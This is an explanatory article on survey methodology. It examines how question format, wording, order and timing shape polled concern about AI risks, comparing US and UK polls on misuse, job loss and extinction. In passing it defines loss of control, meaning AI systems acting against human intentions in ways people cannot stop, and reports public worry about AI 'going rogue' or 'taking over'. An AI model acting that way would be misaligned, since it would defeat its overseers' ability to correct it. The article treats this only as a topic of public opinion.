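# How survey design shapes which AI risks the public and policymakers treat as salient

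## How a survey question shapes its answer

Answers to polls about artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on the form of the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In July, Gallup (2026) asked a random sample of about 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and let them reply in their own words. Fewer than one in 200 gave an answer that Gallup filed under computers and technology.

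Both numbers can be right. The share of people naming technology rose afterwards to 1% in each of the next two readings of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, but most of the gap remained. The two polls differ in subject as well as format, since a threat to the species doesn't fit easily into a question about the problem "facing this country today". They also differ in who raised the danger. *Prompted concern* is worry that people report after a pollster has named a risk, while an *unprompted mention* is a risk that people name themselves in reply to an open question that did not list it. The distinction matters especially for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. Nobody has lived through such an event, so most people have had little occasion to think about it before an interviewer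 raises it.

### From question to answer

Psychologists who study how people answer survey questions describe a process that takes more work than reporting an existing opinion. In 1988, Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided it into four steps: people decide what the issue is, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine those thoughts into a judgement, and fit the judgement to the options offered.

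A respondent asked how concerned they are that AI could threaten humanity first has to decide what "AI" covers (a chatbot, a weapon, a robot in a film) and whether "could" means likely or merely possible. They then recall a few examples, perhaps a headline about a hacked company, a cousin who lost work, or a chatbot's help with a tax form. From these they form an overall impression, which they have to turn into "very", "somewhat", "not so" or "not at all" concerned. People whose feelings range from passing unease to dread can all choose "somewhat concerned".

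*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) presents a model of public opinion with three axioms. The first is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, where a consideration is a reason for favouring one side. The second is that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The third is that which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, with recently used thoughts somewhat more likely to come up. Someone who seldom thinks about a subject may have only one consideration in mind, so their answer depends on the first thing they think of.

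Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about AI, seven reassuring and three alarming, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first. If all ten are equally likely to come first, she will report worry in three interviews out of ten. If the interviewer begins with a sentence about scientists who fear extinction, an alarming thought will come first in nearly every interview and she will report worry, even though her beliefs have hardly changed.

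People often answer the same survey question differently when asked again. The American National Election Studies interviewed the same people twice in 1980, six months apart, about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who emphatically supported more government spending in one interview, citing a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

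Earlier questions can also shift the answers of a whole sample. In a well-known Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans in one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. In the other half, interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% were then willing to admit communist reporters. In a *split-sample experiment* like this one, researchers give randomly selected parts of a sample different versions of a questionnaire, so they can attribute the difference in answers to the version. Such experiments provide the strongest evidence available on the effects of wording and order, stronger than any comparison between two separate polls.

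Researchers disagree about how to interpret this instability. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have no meaningful opinion and politely choose an option more or less at random. An answer made up on the spot by someone with no prior view is called a *non-attitude*. Non-attitudes certainly exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented, and about a third offered an opinion on it. Zaller and Feldman think Converse's diagnosis goes too far for ordinary issues, since someone like the teacher can have strong but different feelings in each interview.

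We cannot tell from a single poll question whether most of Quinnipiac's 73% were expressing non-attitudes or were ambivalent in Zaller and Feldman's sense. We would learn very little about the public from the figure if most were non-attitudes. If the respondents were ambivalent, their worry is real, but it coexists with hopes and indifference that another question could have drawn out just as easily.

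Zaller later wrote that the version of the model in his 1992 book overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judges that the step-by-step account still generates useful research but needs two additions. One is *satisficing*, where respondents save effort by settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. The other treats the interview as a conversation. People assume that a pollster who mentions a risk has some reason to mention it.

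### Choices that move the numbers

Anyone who writes a poll about AI has to make the choices below. The right-hand column lists predictions, based on theory and older experiments, of the direction in which each choice shifts answers. Some of these predictions are much better supported than others.

| Choice | Expected effect on reported concern about AI |
|---|---|
| Open question or closed list (a fixed set of answers) | A list raises the figure for any risk that people rarely volunteer |
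| Length of the list | More items compete for the same picks, so each tends to get fewer |
| Rating or ranking | Separate ratings run higher, because people can call every risk serious; ranking makes AI compete with the cost of living |
| Forced choice between stated positions | Concern falls below the agree/disagree figure, because respondents see the other side |
| Agree/disagree statement | Agreement rises with whatever the statement asserts |
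| Question order | Earlier questions on AI's dangers raise later worry; questions on its benefits lower it |
| "Not sure" option | Both the worried and the unworried shares shrink, as people without a view take the exit |
| Opt-in panel (people who signed up for online surveys) or random sample | Direction unclear: panel members may know more about AI, and some click carelessly |

The order of options in a closed list also affects which ones people choose, an effect Krosnick and Alwin (1987) sought to explain. Researchers usually expect people reading a list to favour the items near the top, and people hearing one to favour the last few, which they can still remember. A pollster who always puts "human extinction" first on the screen should therefore expect its position to raise its share of answers slightly. Many pollsters shuffle the list for each respondent to spread this advantage across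 the options.

The agree/disagree row refers to *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. Another group got the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Some people must therefore have been ready to agree with either statement. When a third group had to choose between the two, a small majority blamed social conditions. The same distortion can affect a poll that asks only whether people agree that AI is dangerous, or only whether they agree that it is beneficial.

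### What a list does, and what a verb does

The classic test of open against closed questions is an experiment that Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in *Science* in 1987. They based it on Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. One random group answered in its own words. The other heard four problems, chosen because hardly anyone volunteers them: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The interviewer told this group that they could name a different problem if they preferred.

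When the question was open, 2.4% of respondents named one of the four items, compared with 60% when the question listed them. The share naming public schools rose from about 1% to 32%. Respondents were free to ignore the list, but most chose from it, which suggests that they took the four items as a sign of the kind of answer the interviewer wanted.

Open questions can also misrepresent what people think. In a second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked for the most important national or world events or changes of the previous half century. Fewer than 2% of respondents volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. The word "event" seems to have made people think of wars and assassinations rather than technologies. Presumably many of the 30% did think the computer was important, once they saw that it counted as an answer.

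British polling about extinction shows a similar but smaller effect. In an open-ended survey in the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults on an opt-in panel to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI. A year earlier, the polling firm YouGov had let people choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose robots or AI. Climate change was at 58% in the open-ended survey but only 38% in YouGov's. Part of that gap arises because people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two items each, while nearly everyone in the open-ended survey wrote down three. Fewer picks per person should have made AI's share lower in YouGov's poll too, but it was higher.

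Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why the results differ. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Alternatively, they may already think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list makes it respectable. The list would create a new judgement in the first case but only reveal an existing one in the second. The comparison cannot show which guess is right, or even that the format caused the whole difference, because different organisations ran the polls in different years.

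Changing a single word can also change how people answer. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment that asked one group "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked another the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a page from a psychology textbook, reprints the wording. Although not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, 62% said the country should not allow such speeches and only 46% said it should forbid them. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, Americans had become more tolerant on both versions, but the gap remained. In 1974, 44% would not allow the speeches and 28% would forbid them. In 1976, the figures were 48% and 21%.

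Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the verb brings an extra consideration to mind. People who mildly object to the speeches will decline both to "allow" and to "forbid" them, so the wording determines whether they are counted as for or against the speeches. A difference in answers caused by wording the same question differently is called a *wording effect*. Questions about whether governments should ban, pause or merely not permit some kind of AI are obvious candidates for this effect.

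Changing the verb shifted responses by 16 to 27 points on a question where many people had at least a rough view, while putting four neglected problems on a list shifted them by almost 58 points. For most of the public, AI catastrophe has been much more like the neglected problems.

### Concern, salience and support for a policy

Reports on AI polls often conflate prompted concern, salience and policy support, which the polls measure separately. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight people give it against other issues. Policy support is whether people favour a particular measure once someone has described it to them.

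Wide gaps between concern and salience also occur on issues other than AI. In April 2026, 73% of American adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem for the country, according to Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), while 3% named healthcare in answer to Gallup's open question. The 73% happens to match Quinnipiac's figure for human survival, and the 3% is not far above Gallup's figure for technology. The low Gallup figure for healthcare is not evidence that Americans are unconcerned about medical bills.

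Road accidents show the same pattern worldwide. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024) found that 16% of adults named them as the greatest risk to their safety, the most common answer. The same poll series also asked how worried people were about each hazard on a list. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) reports that more than 71% were very or somewhat worried about traffic in 2025, and the 2023 figure was within a point of that. Even for a familiar hazard that kills people every day, asking about it by name produces a figure at least four times as high.

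So a large gap does not show that the prompted worry is fake, or that it would count for much when people have to choose. Ranking questions come closer to testing how much it would count. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026) in June, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That share is far above anything in Gallup's open question and well below Quinnipiac's 73%, though the samples and subjects differ too much to compare the three figures precisely.

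People can support a policy without fearing the risk it addresses or treating that risk as a priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. That is more than the share concerned about survival, so some people must want the standards for other reasons. They might be thinking of fraud, or believe that large companies need watching. People also support safety rules for lifts and tinned food without thinking much about either. The 86% figure is therefore poor evidence that 86% fear a catastrophe, and it does not show how many would change their vote over the issue.

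### Too much or too little, compared with what?

*Over-elicitation* is a question design that produces more concern than a stated benchmark, and *under-elicitation* is one that produces less. Both terms are meaningful only relative to that benchmark. Pew's health care question over-elicits by 70 points compared with what people volunteer, but it may not over-elicit at all compared with how people might feel with a hospital bill in front of them.

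The problem is easier with questions of fact. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) points out that a factual question has a true value for each person, at least in theory. Researchers can sometimes check the answers against records, such as a register of who voted, but no such record exists of how afraid someone is of AI. A critic who says that polls exaggerate or understate that fear needs some other standard, and three are in common use.

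**What people volunteer.** Unprompted mention is good evidence of salience, and salience has political consequences. Gallup reports that the party Americans thought better at handling the most important problem won 17 of the 19 presidential elections since 1948 in which it asked the question. In one of the other two, the parties tied on the question. If people rarely mention AI catastrophe unprompted, that is a reason to doubt that it is deciding many votes.

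If few people name AI in answer to an open question, that is weak evidence that they consider the danger small, because a question that allows one answer records only each person's top concern. The wording also affects what people name. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2025 Questions* (2025) has people name the greatest risk to their safety "in your daily life", which makes extinction an unlikely answer. Coding can then hide some concerns about AI. Gallup's July table has no category for AI as such, so a reply like "AI is taking our jobs" could easily be counted under unemployment.

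Some surveys measure what people think after hearing information and argument. In the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", for example, researchers poll a sample, give them balanced briefing material and time to question experts and each other, then poll them again. The final poll can support a claim about what an informed public would want, which is arguably what a legislator ought to care about on an unfamiliar subject. It doesn't show what the public thinks now, because almost no one else has had the briefing. The result also depends heavily on who writes the material and chooses the experts.

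Reflection does not necessarily uncover a firm existing opinion. In a 1987 survey, Zaller and Feldman had some respondents say what came to mind about the main ideas in a question before they answered it. Roughly 75% showed signs of ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48% of those who explained their answers only afterwards. The first group got more prompts, which accounts for some of the difference, but a person who thinks harder about AI may well end up with both more hopes and more fears.

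Well-founded expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe could help show whether public fear or calm is out of proportion to the danger. They could not show whether a poll measured public opinion correctly, since a good poll can accurately record a mistaken fear. Expert opinion is also a less reliable benchmark when experts disagree, and it too is collected through questionnaires. For example, the World Economic Forum's annual risk report draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, who ranked economic confrontation between nations first in the edition covered by RTÉ's *Economic confrontation replaces armed conflict as top risk in WEF survey*. Worry about the long-term effects of weak AI governance had grown in the same edition. The survey produces a ranking without probabilities, and the experts had to interpret the items and search their memories like any other respondents.

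## What the major polls ask about AI risk and what they find

Polls on AI usually differ in sample, date and wording, so the cleanest comparisons are between questions that the same people answered in the same interview. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults two such questions. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the poll's headline 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity." Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

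These options match a common distinction in the debate on AI safety. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The survival question covers both, since a respondent could be imagining an army with AI weapons or an AI that escapes its makers. The 73% result therefore does not show that 73% of Americans fear rogue machines. At most 45% of the concerned group can have chosen autonomous agents, because only 33% of all adults did. At least 25% of all adults must be concerned about survival but more worried about human misuse, because 52% chose misuse and only 27% expressed no concern about survival.

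Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll can't support the word "much", because a forced choice records which danger worries people more, but not by how much. Someone terrified of both dangers who leans slightly towards misuse counts the same as someone who chooses misuse and finds the idea of a rogue agent absurd. Harm by humans using AI is also the broader option. It covers scams, surveillance, propaganda and war, and most people have seen some of these, whereas harm by autonomous agents is a newer idea.

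People can also be concerned about survival while having a fairly good opinion of AI. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, so at least 20% of adults were concerned about survival but did not expect net harm in their own lives. Zaller and Feldman's ambivalent respondents would answer this way.

When pollsters ask about each danger separately, people can report more than one worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, describes a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own and harm people, though another worry about the models was more common. That majority is compatible with the 33% in Quinnipiac's forced choice, because people who worry about autonomous AI can still pick misuse when they may name only one danger. The CBS result is mainly useful for measuring how common concern about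 autonomy is. Quinnipiac's question and a much larger survey from an AI company are better evidence of how that concern ranks against misuse.

### Anthropic's checklist of twenty harms

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published the first results of a survey series called Anthropic Public Record. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.

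Job loss worried the most respondents (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, or people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". At least a quarter of respondents had some worry about each harm on the list, and each harm outside the top three worried fewer than half, so the figure for "going rogue" was between a quarter and a half.

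Misuse also ranked above autonomous AI in this format, where respondents could flag both. That makes the ranking more believable than the forced choice alone would. It also fits Anthropic's observation that the most common fears tended to be near-term and concrete, with a precedent in older technology. Automation, for example, was eliminating jobs long before chatbots existed, and social media had already spread misinformation.

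The percentages are harder to interpret, because the checklist lowers them while the threshold for counting someone as worried raises them. People working through 20 items are likely to flag the ones that stand out and skip some they would have called worrying if an interviewer had asked about each in turn. The word "personally" may also discourage people from flagging dangers to humanity in general. Anthropic set the threshold low, counting a rating of 2 out of 5, labelled "somewhat worried", as worried.

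Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), run five months earlier, gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. It asked how concerned people were that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Of the respondents, 24% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. Pew's report combines the top two answers, which gives 51%. Anthropic's rule would also count the "somewhat" group, giving 82%. Yet the nearest item on Anthropic's list, cognitive dependency, reached only 56%.

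The two items measure slightly different things, since being unable to think for oneself sounds worse than doing less on one's own, and the two samples came from different panels. If those differences had no effect, the low threshold would have added about 31 points and the checklist would have removed about 26. Both effects still look large, and on this item they nearly cancel out. They may not cancel for "going rogue", which is probably easier to pass over on a checklist than a danger people meet at work or at school.

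Anthropic's question about hopes used a different format. People chose their top three from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, ahead of helping people with disabilities at 36%. Anthropic warns that these numbers are not comparable with the ones for fears. Each respondent could flag all 20 fears but only three hopes, so 64% for job loss and 48% for curing disease do not show that fear outweighs hope.

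People who reported a worry in the survey were also often not describing their own situation, even though the question used the word "personally". Only about a fifth of those worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Job loss was feared by 70% of people who never use AI at work, but by 54% of those who use it there every day. Much of this worry seems to be about society, or about a future the respondent hasn't yet encountered. This matters for catastrophic risk, which nobody could report having experienced, because the results give little reason to think respondents needed personal experience of a risk before saying they were worried about it.

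Anthropic's large sample gives its national results a margin of error of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, but that margin covers only chance variation. It doesn't cover any differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, and interviewing more people from the same panel wouldn't remove those differences. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. That is a better starting point, but the cumulative response rate is only 3% because so many people decline to join or later drop out.

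### What people write when Pew asks for a reason

Pew's survey, fielded from 9 to 15 June 2025, also included an open-ended question about AI's risks. Everyone first rated AI's risks for society, and 57% called them high or very high. In a random half of the sample, Pew then asked the 1,515 people who had given either of those ratings for "the main reason you rate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI)" that way. Coders sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could go into several.

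Multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough figure for all adults.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share of those asked | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Harm to the accuracy of information | 18% | 10% |
| Human control of AI, in total | 17% | 10% |
| of which "AI taking over" | 9% | 5% |
| of which "No control over AI" | 8% | 5% |
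| People using AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| No answer | 16% | 9% |

So about one adult in ten both rates the risks as high and gives human control of AI as a reason. That is far more than the handful who name technology when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, which is expected because the questions behind the first figure were already about AI.

The control category is broader than its name suggests. Pew's report on the survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), illustrates it with a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He was worried about legislators and expected the technology to outpace people's ability to foresee its effects, good and bad. He said nothing about machines pursuing aims of their own. The 17% of replies in this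 category include both replies like his and replies about AI taking over.

People who write that AI is "taking over" don't always mean that humans will lose control of it. Kennedy and colleagues quote a teacher who wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" traits such as curiosity and creativity. Her answer appears under the erosion of human abilities, so Pew's coders evidently went by her meaning rather than that phrase. But a short reply such as "it will take over" gives coders no other clues, and the person who wrote it might have meant jobs, schoolwork or the planet. The share of adults who volunteered something close to loss of control, as AI safety researchers use the term, is therefore probably nearer 5% than 10%.

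Other features of the question lower the figure. Pew did not ask the 43% of adults who rated the risks as medium or low, were unsure or gave no rating, and some of them may think loss of control is possible but unlikely. It asked for a main reason, so a second worry often went unrecorded, and one in six of those asked wrote nothing.

The replies also complicate the ranking of misuse above autonomous AI. Human control, at 17%, ranks above "bad purposes, such as scams and hacking", at 11%. The "AI taking over" replies alone rank two points below "bad purposes", but that gap is within the sampling error for a group this size. Misuse is also split across several categories, since a reply about deepfakes was counted under accuracy of information. If coders had put every deliberate deception in one category, they could well have produced the same order as Quinnipiac and Anthropic.

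People volunteer different concerns depending on what the question has just made them think about. Pew asked the other half of its sample to explain their ratings of AI's *benefits*. Among the 421 people in that half who rated the benefits low or very low, only 7% mentioned human control. These respondents were not enthusiastic about AI, but the question had them thinking about what it was failing to deliver.

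Earlier questions may have had a similar effect. In Pew's published question order, respondents had already answered questions about telling AI-made content from human work, how much control they had over AI in their own lives, and people becoming less able to do things on their own. The three largest categories of reply concern the same three subjects. The match could be a coincidence, since these are natural things to worry about, and Pew did not vary the order of those questions in a way that would test this. But Zaller and Feldman's model, in which recently used thoughts come to mind first, predicts this pattern.

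Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, but only about 5% of all adults mentioned it in Pew's open question, the same share that mentioned "AI taking over". As with health care and road accidents, a drop of that size is not evidence that the prompted worry is fake.

### Human control, extinction and polls that ask about neither

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about loss of control as a task for government. About eight in ten adults in its September 2026 survey called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, leads with the same two results.

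Ratings tend to be high when people rate each item separately, but these respondents did distinguish between aims. About half rated promoting technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Both were about 30 points below the eight in ten who said so of keeping AI "under human control". The ratings don't show how many of those eight in ten had rogue AI in mind, since the phrase would appeal equally to someone who wants a doctor to check a chatbot's diagnosis. The same survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, but any risk could lead a person to answer "too fast".

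Poll questions about extinction vary in their verbs. Quinnipiac asked about systems that *could* threaten human survival. A Politico poll seems to have used "could" as well. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the poll as showing that most Americans accept AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sincerely say yes to a question about what "could" happen.

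The online magazine The Argument asked about likelihood instead, polling 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% need not conflict, since people routinely worry about things they consider unlikely, such as house fires. However, headlines tend to ignore the difference between the questions and report both numbers as the share of Americans who "fear AI extinction".

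Some careful surveys include no question about catastrophic AI risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran two waves in 2026 with a random-sample panel, one of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and one of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists every AI question in both waves. The main one was "what type of impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have" over the next ten years, on areas ranging from medical research to household utility bills. None of the 13 areas across the two waves was catastrophe, human survival or control over AI systems.

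In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Someone who looked only at this survey would conclude that privacy was the public's greatest fear about AI. But job loss ranked first on Anthropic's list, and the erosion of human abilities ranked first in answers to Pew's open question. Each result is accurate for the question and options that respondents were given. Annenberg didn't offer extinction as an option, so its results can't show how many people would have chosen it.

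Pew's 2025 survey had no closed question about catastrophe. Its questions about control asked whether people could decide how AI is used in their own lives, and 61% wanted more of this control. That is weak evidence that people fear losing control of AI, because someone annoyed by an unwanted chatbot on a bank's website could give the same answer.

Annenberg's results suggest that most people have reasonably stable general attitudes to AI. It interviewed 1,241 people twice, four months apart, and their answers about AI's overall effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. The figure would have been far lower if most respondents had been making up answers on the spot. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, so its results don't show whether opinions on that are also stable.

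Annenberg's spring questions also distinguish worry about society from worry about oneself. Twenty-nine percent of adults were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, half the 58% who expected in the summer that AI would be bad for employment. Part of the difference arises because 30% of the spring sample were not working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried, still well below 58%.

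The table below brings these questions together, with quotation marks around wording taken directly from the pollster.

| Poll | Sample and dates | Question or item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; released 30 September 2026 | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Forced choice: more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents |
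| CBS News | US public; published 18 September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own and harm people | Most worried |
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders | US adults; September 2026 | Importance of the government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters; 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
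| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults; 16 June to 19 July 2026 | Expected impact over ten years, by area | 69% negative for privacy; no item on catastrophe or loss of control |
| Anthropic, fielded by YouGov | 51,993 people aged 16 and over; 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Flag any of 20 harms, then rate worry | 64% job loss; between 25% and 50% "going rogue" |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 adults; 9 to 15 June 2025 | "How would you rate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for society" | 57% high or very high |
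| Pew Research Center | 1,515 adults who rated the risks high; same survey | Open question: main reason for that rating | 17% human control of AI |

### Dates and news

The surveys in the table were taken at different times, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the questions alone. The two oldest date from 2025, while the polls with the largest majorities on survival and human control all appeared in September and October 2026. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Ortutay and Sanders write that the possibility of AI evading human control has become a more pressing concern, and mention that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People interviewed in those weeks had much more reason to think about loss of control than people interviewed in June 2025.

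The news also affects what pollsters ask. An editor who commissions a poll while rogue agents are in the news will probably want to ask about them. Alarming news can therefore raise both concern and the number of polls that measure it, and a chart compiled from the available polls would show some increase even if nobody had changed their mind.

Repeating an identical question avoids this difficulty. The questions repeated in 2026 show little movement in general attitudes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, little changed from March. Annenberg found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country in its spring wave and 39% in its summer wave, a difference within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the same two waves, so the survey was able to detect changes in opinion.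 But Annenberg's fieldwork ended on 19 July, so it could not reflect events in August or September, and a question about daily life may not pick up a new fear about human survival.

Larger shifts have happened before. Pew has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, under eight months later, and has stayed close to that level since. Opinion on specific topics also moved before this summer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025.

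Changes of 10 to 14 points are large for opinion polling, but much smaller than the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the one in ten respondents who volunteered a concern about control to Pew. Two questions in the same Quinnipiac survey, asked on the same dates, produced figures of 73% for any threat to survival and 33% for autonomous agents as the greater concern. Format and subject therefore probably explain most of the widest gaps, with timing adding to them.

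Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Fewer than half of Anthropic's respondents worried about AI "going rogue" in late 2025, while most of CBS's respondents worried about something similar the following September. The public may have become more alarmed, or people who would have skipped the item on a list of 20 may have said they were worried when asked directly. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, and if it keeps the same list and threshold, the next wave should show how much of the difference was due to the date.

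## The case that polls overstate fear of AI catastrophe

Some critics of AI polling think that much of the fear reported in headlines comes from the questionnaire. They argue that when a pollster names human extinction, few respondents already had it in mind. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give, and if the question is a statement to agree or disagree with, agreeing is easier still. Journalists then add up the worried answers and present them as a public priority, although the pollster never asked anyone to weigh the danger against other concerns.

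The people who make parts of this argument include several pollsters. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, told The Verge in 2026 that when people are asked what is on their minds, AI and data centres "aren't rising to the top of the list — at least not yet". Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for Rethink Priorities, worried that questions on such a new subject might collect "pseudo-opinions", which are much the same as Converse's non-attitudes. Their main complaint is that a poll percentage is poor evidence of how much people's worries about AI matter to them, not that the public has no such worries.

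### Naming the danger

In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about the end of humanity. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Critics on social media and in the press pointed out that an earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made people more pessimistic.

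In response to the criticism, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the question criticized as loaded to after the one on extinction, dropped another about AI overtaking human intelligence, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Again, 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat. Because YouGov made all the changes at once, some could have cancelled others out. Still, the result counts against the view that the loaded question had produced most of the worry.

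The second poll also contains better evidence for the sceptics. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about specific causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. At least 23% of respondents must have expressed concern about nuclear extinction after expressing little or none about extinction in general. YouGov attributes this to the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it. For AI the excess is only three points, which is within the margin of error, but this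 is a minimum because the 46% worried about AI may include many people who were not among the 43%.

Further down the list, 31% were concerned that a global inability to have children would end humanity, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. If a quarter of the sample said they were concerned about aliens, some of those who said they were concerned about AI were presumably also just agreeing that it would be bad if it happened.

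A later poll allows a rough estimate of how much of this concern disappears when respondents have to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to select up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war was selected by 55%, robots or AI by 16%, and an alien invasion by 2%. Compared with the earlier poll, the alien figure fell by more than nine-tenths, the AI figure by about two-thirds, and the nuclear figure by only a sixth. These fractions are approximate because the polls were two years apart and likelihood isn't the same as concern. But they suggest that worry about AI extinction was less firm than worry about nuclear war and much firmer than worry about aliens.

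Pollsters can also prompt the alarming thought by the way they define AI. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% of Americans expected it to do more harm than good, while 9% expected more good than harm. That April, Elsey and Moss asked a similar question without the description and found that 31% expected more harm and 48% expected more good. They suspect that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine hostile machines. But the definition can't explain the whole difference, because Elsey and Moss also offered more gradations of good and harm, and only 19% of their respondents expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll.

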